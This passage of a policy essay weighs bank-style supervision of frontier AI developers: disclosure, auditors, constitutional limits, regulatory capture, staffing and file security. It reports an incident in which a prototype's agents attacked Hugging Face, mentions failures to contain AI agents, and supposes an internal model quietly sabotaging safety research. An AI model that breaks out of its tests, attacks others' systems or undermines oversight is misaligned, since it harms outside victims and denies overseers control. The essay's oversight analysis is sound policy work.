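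GovAI recommends that governments require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. If California had had such rules, the June alert might have been reportable before the agents reached Hugging Face. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, which could cover the questions METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine.

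Some of its other proposals address practical problems that the hack exposed. Companies would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its developer, so that a victim wouldn't have to wait for the developer to recognise its own model. They would also have to plan how to fix failures and share the lessons with other developers, and officials would check that they made the changes.

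Companies may be reluctant to report near misses to an authority that can punish them. GovAI therefore suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give some protection to companies that report early and candidly. If the protection were too generous, a company could report a failure mainly to avoid a penalty. Companies would also have a reason to define near misses as narrowly as they could if the protection were too weak.

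Under these proposals, officials would learn much more about incidents but no more about most of the other items in the first table. They would know that a model had misbehaved, but might not know how many people were using it or that a reviewer had objected to its use a month earlier. They would also have little to compare the incident with. Ten near misses in a quarter would be alarming at a company with 50 agents but perhaps unremarkable at one with 50,000.

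### Three gaps in the law

In a paper published in January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three reasons why internal systems could escape oversight. Since then, Illinois has passed its law, the Commission has gained its enforcement powers, and Anthropic has given METR employee-like access. The gaps the paper described have narrowed, though by different amounts.

It is often unclear whether a law covers internal deployment at all, as with the EU's exclusions for research. California's and New York's laws explicitly mention internal use and require companies to review risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company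 access, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to a model used only internally.

The Hugging Face hack suggests that the scope problem is wider than the first table implies. The prototype was taking a test, not doing work for OpenAI's staff, so the company could have argued that it wasn't in internal use. California's summaries might then have left it out. Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on what a system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The prototype would have met the last of these tests, but officials would still have to trust the company to report that. They could more easily verify a threshold based on the computing power a company spends running a model, but computing power might not track how dangerous the model is.

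The second gap Kwon and Casper identify is that the law relies on assessments at a single point in time, while internal systems keep changing. Quarterly summaries reduce this problem but don't solve it. If OpenAI had sent California summaries on 30 June and 30 September, the whole Hugging Face hack would have happened between them. The June summary, if it mentioned the prototype at all, would have described it before it attacked anyone. OpenAI shut down all work on the model on 25 July, more than two months before the September summary.

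A company could keep a continuous record of changes to its models, test results and incidents for officials to inspect. This option, one of several that Kwon and Casper discuss, would suit a bank-style supervisor or an embedded evaluator better than an office that receives four documents a year. It would be expensive, partly because someone with enough technical knowledge would have to read the records.

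The third gap is information asymmetry. Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how company staff use them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which officials need information to establish that a law covers a system, but can't demand that information until they have established that the law applies. The EU's notification rule helps with the first step, but nobody in government routinely learns how company staff use the models.

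Kwon and Casper also argue that internal systems produce none of the outside signals that public products do. That claim proved slightly too strong in 2026, when Hugging Face noticed that something was attacking it and outside researchers found the posts on the German website. But the agents had already affected Hugging Face, and the researchers happened to be looking in the right place. Outsiders would see no such signs if a model quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research.

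## Should AI regulators have the same access as bank supervisors?

Wills has made the fullest argument that they should. It has four premises, and some have much better evidence behind them than others.

### Wills's argument

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that companies know more about their models than governments do. Anthropic says it hosts evaluators partly to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. Wills points out that governments already supervise other fields where companies have more expertise than officials, such as aviation and drug safety.

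But a right to read documents helps only officials who can understand them. Thomas (2026) estimates in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far more than American civil servants do. Wills hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract some talented people anyway.

Wills also argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. He considers many of the most serious risks speculative for now, so he wants governments to watch closely, build expertise and hold off on rigid requirements until they have evidence of danger. He admits that companies may not know how to comply when the standard is a supervisor's judgment. The speed of change is a problem for examiners too. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating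 them. Still, examiners can change their questions within a week, while changing a law may take years.

The best-supported premise is that serious risks can arise before release. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August 2026. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Supervisors could learn about models in internal use and about jumps in capability that a company had not yet made public.

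Finally, Wills argues that officials who have both information and discretion can respond in proportion to the danger. They could start by spreading good safety practices from one developer to the others, and keep harsher measures, up to revoking a licence, for serious risks. Companies would have a reason to be candid, because it could earn them lighter oversight.

This last premise is the weakest, because it assumes that supervisors will use their discretion. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had plenty of discretion but mostly waited. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026) summarises research that is more encouraging about what supervisors know than about how promptly they act. In that research, supervisors typically identify troubled banks before they fail, and examiners add insight that public data lacks.

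Wills proposes that legislators ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Examiners could then follow a company from one model to the next. Supervision would also be affordable because there are so few companies. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest banking groups, and the United States has fewer than eight frontier developers.

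### What would AI companies get in return?

Banks tolerate examiners partly because the government gives them a licence to take deposits, insurance that stops most depositors from panicking, and emergency loans from the central bank. The government also has a financial reason to examine banks, since it may have to pay when one fails. An AI developer in the United States needs no licence to train a model, and nobody insures its customers against its failure.

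Wills's ban would create a kind of licence, but it would only give companies back something they can already do. Legislators could offer several things that companies might actually want:

- **Protection from some lawsuits.** Nuclear operators have had this since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act limited their liability for accidents. It would also weaken one of a developer's reasons to be careful.
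- **Permission to cooperate on safety.** Thomas would exempt safety coordination from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
- **Government contracts.** Federal agencies could buy only from developers that meet agreed safety standards.
- **Predictability.** A developer would know what officials could ask for, and what would happen after a bad finding.

Predictability may be the most valuable benefit. Thomas thinks neither the developers nor the government is happy with the improvised restrictions officials placed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026.

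A government can justify inspections without offering companies a benefit in return. It inspects chemical plants because an explosion could kill the neighbours, and it doesn't insure the plants' customers in exchange. The same reasoning applies to an AI model that could break into other companies' computers. But without such a benefit, developers would have less reason to cooperate and more reason to challenge the law in court.

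### What would an examiner measure against?

A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum and draw on the records of thousands of failed banks. An AI regulator has no equivalent standard or record of failures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* states that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models reach the top of the scale on existing tests, and published results often omit their uncertainty.

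In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) also considers a law that would require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build its successor. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely, asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether the model was safe enough.

One could conclude that access without agreed standards would produce only paperwork. Examiners who couldn't tell whether a risk was acceptable would criticise the things they could judge, such as missing signatures and late reports. Companies would hire people to fix those problems without making their models any safer. Bank supervisors have often made the mistake of focusing on such procedural faults, even with capital ratios to guide them.

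But examiners can establish some important facts without any standard. If staff tell directors that testing is complete when two tests are unfinished, the statement is false whatever anyone thinks about the danger. Examiners can also hold a company to its own safety framework and compare how several companies handle the same risk.

Access can also help regulators set standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* imagines a developer called Unicorn AI, where 10 to 12 federal examiners work permanently. Government testers find that a new model is better at hacking than the company's own tests had indicated. The company halts internal deployment, as its framework requires at that level. A few months later, the regulator sets a more thorough test of hacking ability as the minimum for every developer. The scenario is fiction by an advocacy group, so it illustrates how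 such a system could work but isn't evidence that it would.

Banking history offers some support for starting inspections before precise standards exist. Federal examiners began inspecting national banks in the 1860s, but American regulators didn't set explicit minimum ratios of capital to assets until 1981. Those early examiners could, however, estimate whether a borrower would repay a loan, and they soon learned whether they had been right. An AI examiner would have very few catastrophes to learn from, and so might need years to judge whether a company's risks were low enough, though the examiner could judge early on whether the company was honest and followed its own rules.

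### Are nuclear power and aviation better models?

Banking is only one of the comparisons on offer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a counterpart to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a model's release, while OpenAI's Sam Altman prefers an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The three American systems of domestic oversight compare with AI as follows:

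| | Banks | Nuclear plants | Aircraft | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gets | A licence, deposit insurance and central bank loans | A licence and limited liability | Permission to sell the aircraft | Nothing comparable |
| What officials measure against | Capital, liquidity and past failures | Engineering limits and the estimated chance of core damage | Design standards and accident investigations | Mostly the company's own framework |
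| What changes between inspections | Loans and trades, every day | Little, since a design lasts for decades | Little, since design changes need approval | Models, tools and permissions, sometimes every day |

A nuclear accident, like an AI accident, could harm people who never bought anything from the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every plant because much of their work is physical, such as checking pumps and watching operators in the control room. Most of what an examiner at an AI company needs is in documents and logs, so an account on the company's systems would matter more than a permanent desk in its offices.

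The FAA approves an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the manufacturer then builds many copies. This kind of approval would suit a model that a company finishes, tests and sells, but would be a poor fit for an internal model that engineers retrain every week and never release.

Aviation also shows that a regulator needs good information to use its power to block a product well. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had approved the design, and in 2020 a congressional committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency about the flight control software involved in the crashes. An AI regulator that could block releases but couldn't read internal documents might likewise allow an unsafe release because it lacked information.

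On balance, banking is the best model for routine access because bank examiners study how a complicated company makes decisions while its business keeps changing. Aviation is a better model for approving a finished product, and nuclear power is a better model for justifying the public's claim to inspect.

### Could disclosure and lawsuits do the job?

By the test in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's case fails if a less intrusive approach would work.

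John Bailey, who defends the states' transparency laws, would start with disclosure. A January 2026 article in Lawfare endorses Amodei's view at the time that government should "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". Lorica would rely mainly on existing laws for each industry that uses AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

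Disclosure has an advantage over supervision because thousands of researchers, competitors and journalists can read a published report, whereas an examiner's findings reach a few officials who can't discuss them. Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm even if no official understands its technology. Neither disclosure nor liability requires a powerful new agency.

The main weakness of disclosure is that the company writes it. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, yet Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had concluded that transparency alone was no longer enough. Reporting duties have a similar weakness. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident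 Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia to the AI Office. This may be partly because it is unclear which incidents the law covers.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, since no company could pay damages greater than its own worth. Weil proposes awarding extra damages in smaller cases where a company had risked something much worse. This requires a smaller accident that injures someone and reaches a court. If a company's internal model quietly sabotaged safety research, there might be no injured person to bring a suit. Disclosure and liability would both work better alongside access, because examiners could check what companies publish and make sure they preserve the records a court might need.

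### Could independent auditors do it?

Private auditors are the most serious alternative. An article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would have outside experts assess whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. The article predicts that verification would become a profession, attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Anthropic has proposed a law that would require developers to hire an independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, it suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

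Auditors can pay more than the government, work for several developers and publish their findings. But the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that evaluators paid by the industry could resemble the credit-rating agencies that lost the public's trust in 2008, when the companies whose securities they rated were paying them. An assignment system would remove much of that problem. A law could also guarantee auditors access to documents, as Illinois's does, so in principle they could read nearly everything a supervisor could.

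The remaining difference is authority. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, notes that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers. She thinks evaluators whom a company picks and can ignore would look a lot like an internal compliance department, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. In the same report, Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, says evaluators have no veto but can make sure a developer knows about a risk before it decides.

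AI developers could have both auditors and supervisors, as banks do. A small AI regulator could leave most of the technical checking to auditors and concentrate on what the auditors found and how the company responded. But a country with only a few developers may not need a new auditing industry. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent.

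### Could companies police themselves?

President Trump praised the companies' self-policing when they signed the White House accord, and the technology investor David Sacks has mocked Amodei's proposal as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (Fortune (2026)). Their view has some merit, because a company's engineers know its systems best and can often fix a flaw the same day. The company also has its own reason to be careful, since a disaster could ruin it. Requiring officials to approve each step would probably slow American developers and perhaps help Chinese ones.

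Competition is the main problem with this view. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?* that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest laboratories said progress was too fast and none of them could slow down alone. A company can sincerely want to finish its tests and still cut them short because a rival is about to release a model. Companies can also do less than they promised. In September Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements OpenAI signed in November fall short of that pledge, though he credits the company for doing this much voluntarily.

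Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis favours a compromise modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. An earlier Lawfare article proposed limiting such a body to catastrophic risks. In Thomas's detailed design, every frontier developer would have to join, and independent members would outnumber industry members on the board. A government agency could veto the body's rules, or write its own if the body failed to act. A charge on computing power would pay for salaries that could compete with the developers'.

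The body's examiners would audit a developer's practices from the choice of training data onwards, and models for internal use would also have to pass safety tests. Its supporters therefore accept that someone needs deep access, and disagree with Wills mainly about who should employ the examiners. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same advantages, but doubts that it would. An AI examination could uncover something with national security value in its own right, which no FINRA examination has ever done, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

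### What does the US Constitution allow?

The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, protects businesses as well as homes, but it leaves agencies a lot of room to demand documents. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court let an agency seek business records without first showing that anyone had probably broken the law. The inquiry needed a lawful purpose, and the request had to be relevant and reasonably specific. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Court added that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law. A company can ask a judge to review a demand before complying.

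Officials who want to enter a building face stricter rules. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if a business refused to let them in. They could get one without evidence of a violation, however, by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle junkyard, officials can inspect such a business without a warrant if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary, and the law limits inspectors' discretion well enough to take the place of a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to these industries, and said it had recognised only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards.

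AI developers would probably not qualify today for the exception that allows warrantless inspections of closely regulated industries, because few laws govern them. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, the Supreme Court said that recent regulation alone does not disqualify a dangerous new industry such as nuclear power. Congress could improve an AI supervisor's chances by specifying what examiners may inspect and how often, and by letting companies challenge inspections in court. It could also make consent to inspections a condition of a licence, though a court might not accept unlimited consent.

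A company has a stronger First Amendment argument against a law that makes it write something new than against an examiner's request for a memo that already exists. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), judges are lenient when a law requires businesses to include plain, uncontroversial facts in their advertising, but they are much less lenient when it requires opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court kept California from enforcing a requirement that online businesses write reports for the state on the risk of exposing children to harmful material. A developer could cite that decision against a duty to write risk assessments. The state could reply that whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a factual question, unlike whether an article is harmful to children.

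Two other protections are narrower. An employee can decline to answer questions if the answers might be incriminating, but the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a company cannot withhold documents on that ground. And under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the government may owe a company compensation if it publishes trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential.

The Constitution also affects who the supervisor answers to. Thomas explains that since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A federal AI supervisor's attitude to developers could therefore change with each election. A private body like FINRA would be better insulated from these changes, but a government agency would have to approve its rules before they took effect.

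### Reading documents and stopping models

Wills's definition of supervision combines access to information with the authority to act on it, but legislators could grant one without the other. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it, and observe that no structure currently connects the two.

Reading a risk assessment unnecessarily does much less harm than wrongly halting a model. If examiners read an assessment and find nothing wrong, the company has lost some staff time and run some risk of a leak. If they wrongly halt a model, the company could lose months of work and its lead over competitors, and the public might wait longer for a useful medicine. Officials should therefore need much less evidence to read an assessment than to halt a model. Not knowing what an assessment contains is a reasonable ground for reading it, but a very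 poor one for halting a model.

Bullock (2026) argues that governments can gather information now, through measures such as reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, without significantly harming innovation. *Radical Optionality* also recommends building this ability early, because officials will need the expertise if much more powerful systems arrive. Both describe lighter measures than a bank examiner's access, which would cost companies more. But their reasoning also applies fairly well to such access, and someone who opposes all limits on AI development could still accept it.

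Hill objects that oversight without power may achieve little. Examiners with no power to act would still have some influence, since they could question directors, compare companies and alert an authority that can act. But they could do little if the directors understood the danger and went ahead anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers would delay it after a warning sign, by choice or because the law made them.

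US officials have used export controls to take a model offline, but they currently have no routine access to the developer's own assessment of it. With better information, they might have issued a narrower order, or none.

A power to stop can also be much narrower than a ban on a model. If an internal model worked overnight without monitoring, an examiner might need only the power to suspend its access to the company's servers during those hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation would leave most such decisions to rules the company wrote in advance, and keep a separate emergency order for imminent and severe harm that existing standards had not anticipated. In its scenario, government testers have 30 days to examine a model before internal use. The company may then go ahead unless the testers ask for more time in writing, with a reason.

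A deadline for officials' decisions protects companies from indefinite delay, but it can also make a safeguard meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed framework that would require CAISI to test each model before release but wouldn't let it block the release. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could proceed. The test would then constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

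## What could go wrong with such access, and how could it be limited?

A supervisor with too few skilled staff might run out of time and let a dangerous model through. Other dangers include employees writing less down, thieves stealing the regulator's files, examiners coming to side with the company, and the public mistaking access for approval. Wills acknowledges most of these problems but thinks none outweighs the case for supervision. Bank supervisors have faced all of them, so their experience gives some idea of how serious the problems are and which remedies might help.

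### Candour and lawyers' advice

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the financial crisis. He could question anyone, on condition that the results stayed secret. According to ProPublica, his team held nothing back because they expected no outsider to read the report. Two years later, a commission Congress created to investigate the crisis released the report along with hundreds of other documents.

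The promise of secrecy made Beim's report franker, but the report did not stay secret. Whenever a safety team at an AI company wrote something that a regulator could read, it would have to consider that the document might not stay secret either.

Companies could also route documents through their lawyers. If a law firm commissions the tests of a new model, the company may claim that the results are privileged and refuse to show them to anyone. Such claims don't always succeed, and a judge made Capital One produce a report on its data breach even though the bank's lawyers had arranged it. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts, so an engineer couldn't make an incident log privileged by sending a copy to the legal department.

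Real legal advice is harder to share safely. Banks can show it to their supervisors without losing legal privilege, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains no similar rule for AI developers. The bill's exemption from public records requests wouldn't stop someone suing a developer from arguing that the company gave up its privilege by showing officials a lawyer's memo.

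That argument might well succeed. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that a party could not share privileged papers with the government and still withhold them from its opponents. Courts are more likely to uphold the privilege when officials have forced a company to hand papers over, so companies that share them voluntarily run a greater risk of losing it.

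New York may be an accidental exception, because the New York State Senate's text places the new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which is also the state's bank supervisor. The federal law that preserves banks' privilege applies to "any person" who submits information to a state bank supervisor as part of any supervisory or regulatory process. An AI developer could argue that this covers its submissions. A judge might decide that Congress had only banking in mind, and a careful lawyer wouldn't rely on the argument until a court had accepted it.

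A rule for AI modelled on banking would need to settle four points:

- Giving a document to the supervisor doesn't waive the company's privilege against anyone else.
- The protection continues if the supervisor shares the document with another agency or an outside expert.
- Test results, logs and other facts don't become privileged because a lawyer commissioned or received them.
- The law states whether officials can insist on seeing privileged papers, which banking law leaves open.

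Congress would be the best body to pass such a rule because federal courts apply their own law of privilege to federal claims. A California statute might not protect a developer whose shareholders sued it under federal securities law.

Employees could still move difficult conversations to private messaging apps. Financial regulators require firms to keep their staff's business messages, and since 2021 American regulators have fined firms more than $2 billion over staff who used personal apps. An AI law could include the same requirement, though it wouldn't cover conversations in person.

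### Protecting the regulator's files

In April 2025 the OCC (2025) told Congress that intruders, whom it had discovered in February, had read its executives' and employees' emails, including highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* reports that the breach began in June 2023, about 20 months before the OCC discovered it, and involved more than 150,000 emails.

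Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, report that banks routinely give the OCC assessments of weaknesses in their own computer security, as well as financial figures. The security assessments may have been the more dangerous material to expose. Two months after the breach was discovered, the OCC had not told the banks whether the intruders had taken any of them.

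After a security breach, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. A former OCC lawyer called this a "fundamental breakdown" of the agency's authority to examine banks. But OCC examiners working at the banks could still see what they needed.

An AI supervisor's files could be even more attractive to thieves. They might describe how to get round a model's safeguards, how close it came to helping someone make a biological weapon, or how a company trains its models. A foreign intelligence service could find all of this for every leading developer in one place.

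The simplest protection is for officials to take away as little as possible, and the limits could depend on the material:

| Material | Where officials could read it | What they could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Board papers, decision memos and audit reports | The company's offices, or a secure connection to its systems | Their own notes |
| Incident logs and security flaws | The company's offices | Notes without the details an attacker would need |
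| Tests involving biological or chemical weapons | A secure room without phones or internet access | Conclusions only |
| Model weights and source code | The company's own computers | Nothing |

When an examiner reads files on the premises, a company that controls them can see which ones interest the examiner and might alter them later. The law could require companies to preserve everything an examiner opens. The examiner could also take away a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if anyone changes them. Companies could also be barred from logging what officials read, much as the European Commission can already stop developers from recording its tests.

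Officials would still need notes in their own offices to compare one developer with another. They could protect these notes with the kinds of precautions METR takes with developers' secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and lets only the researchers testing a model see its output. It also commissions security tests at least once a year. It warns staff about small slips, such as naming a project in a calendar entry that appears on a screen outside a meeting room.

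### Examiners who side with the company

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as an industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of the public's. It doesn't require bribery. Beim found that New York Fed examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, who softened findings until everyone could agree on them. Some staff thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

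Beim urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up. In October 2011 it hired one, a lawyer called Carmen Segarra, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. The Fed fired her seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014.

Many of the recordings are about a deal between Goldman and Banco Santander, a Spanish bank. Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares for a few years, which helped Santander appear to meet a new capital requirement early. The head of the New York Fed's team at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a "no objection" from the New York Fed. When a Goldman executive said the clause was only for Goldman's benefit, the examiners didn't press the point. One of them later worried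 that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, although the law required Goldman to answer.

The Santander deal is weaker evidence of capture than it first appears. William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, told senators that his lawyers considered the deal legal and that Spain's central bank had no objection, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015). Supervisors may have let the deal go ahead because they lacked the authority to block a legal transaction.

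In another, more troubling recording, made a week before Segarra lost her job, her boss spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to get her to change her finding that Goldman had no policy on conflicts of interest. She offered to let her superiors overrule her once she had submitted it, but this wasn't enough. The New York Fed says it fired her for poor performance. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right. Whatever her faults, her superiors could have let her record her finding and written down why they disagreed.

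Dudley described several remedies at the Senate hearing. Examiners had to move to another bank after three to five years, spent more time at the New York Fed's offices, and were assessed each year partly on whether they spoke up. More examinations compared several banks at once. Important decisions were made by a committee drawn from across the Federal Reserve, on which the New York Fed had only three of the 16 seats.

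These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Changing the supervisory team was not enough at Silicon Valley Bank, where the new team that took over in 2021 hesitated to contradict the old team's rating.

Rotating examiners would also be harder in AI. Five years is a long time in this industry, and there are few companies to rotate among. An examiner who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would arrive knowing a direct competitor's research secrets. An agency could move examiners every two years, staggering the moves so that someone on each team always knew the company, and let them take only general lessons with them.

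Regulators can also be captured through the prospect of jobs at the companies they supervise. The day before the hearing, news broke that a former New York Fed examiner working at Goldman had received confidential information from an old colleague. A cooling-off period, during which former examiners can't work for a company they supervised, makes this less likely and gives the company's secrets time to go out of date. American law imposes a one-year period on some senior bank examiners, and Congress could extend this to everyone on an AI team. But a long ban would deter the engineers whom the agency most needs. Paying them during the ban would help. If 20 people left each year on salaries of $200,000, a year's pay for each would cost $4 million annually.

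### How many people would it take?

Three existing arrangements give a rough idea of the staff needed to supervise five developers:

| Arrangement | Staff per company or plant | Total for five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant | Usually at least 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| Federal Reserve team at one of the largest banking groups in 2014 | 15 to 20 | 5 × 15 = 75 to 5 × 20 = 100 |

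The nuclear figure is too low for AI because visiting specialists carry out many of the inspections at a plant. METR's team assesses risks but doesn't have to write formal findings, defend them in court or check that a board has acted on them. A total of 75 to 100 people is therefore a more reasonable starting point, plus some lawyers and security staff that the teams could share.

An AI supervisor would find it harder to hire good people than to hire enough of them. The man who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman was an experienced lawyer but had never worked as an examiner. Few people can both understand a company's tests and tell when meeting minutes have left something out, so the supervisor would need some people with each skill.

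The engineers are the expensive part. Thomas estimated that a good one earns about $1 million a year, while most US civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000. Suppose 30 of 100 examiners were engineers on market pay and the other 70 earned $200,000 each:

- Engineers: 30 × $1 million = $30 million
- Other examiners: 70 × $200,000 = $14 million
- Total: $44 million a year, or $8.8 million for each developer

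Paying everyone $200,000 would cost $20 million a year, and paying the engineers market rates would add $24 million. Even $8.8 million is less than 2% of revenue for the smallest company that California counts as a large developer. Companies could cover the cost through fees, as they will for New York's office, according to BillTrack50. The political problem is probably bigger than the financial one, because legislators would have to let some examiners earn several times as much as the head of their agency. Congress already lets bank regulators pay more than most agencies do, but far less than $1 million.

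### A dedicated team that never stops looking

The Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks supervise continuously, gathering information throughout the year instead of in one big examination. Each team is dedicated to one company and gets to know its systems, habits and people. Beim recommended continuous monitoring to the New York Fed as early as 1997.

At an AI developer, this could work in layers. Software might send the team a daily count of alerts from the systems that monitor internal agents. Each week the company would list new internal models and new permissions for existing ones. The team would meet the head of safety every month and could ask, as Federal Reserve staff do, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A few times a year the team would study one subject in depth, perhaps by repeating a test that had produced a surprisingly good result.

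The layers support each other. A sudden drop in alerts could mean that the agents are behaving better or that someone has turned off part of the monitoring. The team could ask about the drop within days, whereas an examiner who visits once a year might never notice it. Continuous supervision still depends on the company to select and organise most of the information, because even 20 people couldn't read everything a large developer produces.

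Officials can supervise a company continuously without having permanent offices on its site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have such offices at power plants, and the OCC stations examiners inside the largest banks, but British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices.

Officials who read an AI company's secret files on its premises have less for hackers to steal, and they may overhear something useful while they are there. But Beim thought some of the New York Fed's deference came from its staff's natural wish to get on with people they saw every day. A dedicated team could reasonably be based at the agency and visit the company several days a month to read sensitive files and interview staff. It might move in temporarily after a serious incident or while it tested a model.

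### When access looks like approval

The "no objection" clause in the Santander deal caused the New York Fed another problem, because it implied that the Fed had approved the deal. Dudley told senators that his staff made Goldman explain to Santander that the Fed had not approved it. Goldman also had to show that it wasn't claiming the Fed's approval for any other transactions.

An AI company would have similar reasons to advertise that it is supervised. A hospital choosing a model might be reassured to learn that federal examiners visited the developer every week, even if they had spent the year criticising it. The supervisor couldn't correct that impression without revealing confidential findings. The law could forbid companies from presenting supervision as an endorsement. California's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk might already cover some of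 these claims.

Officials who see a danger and do nothing may also share the blame. Beim found that New York Fed staff had noticed risks building up before 2008 and had given long presentations about them, but no meeting ended with a decision to act. The blame would mostly be political, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) that federal law shields the government from lawsuits over regulators' judgments in supervising a savings institution day to day. A company could still tell a jury that its supervisor had read the same memo and raised no objection. Legislators could prevent this by stating that a supervisor's silence is no defence.

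Fear of blame can discourage supervisors from requesting documents, because an examiner who reads an alarming memo becomes partly responsible for it and one who never asks for it can claim ignorance. The agency could counter this by recording which documents it chose not to request and how it responded to those it read. These records, combined with the deadlines and named officials that Tarullo proposes, would make it harder to ignore a problem quietly.

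### What a legislature would have to decide

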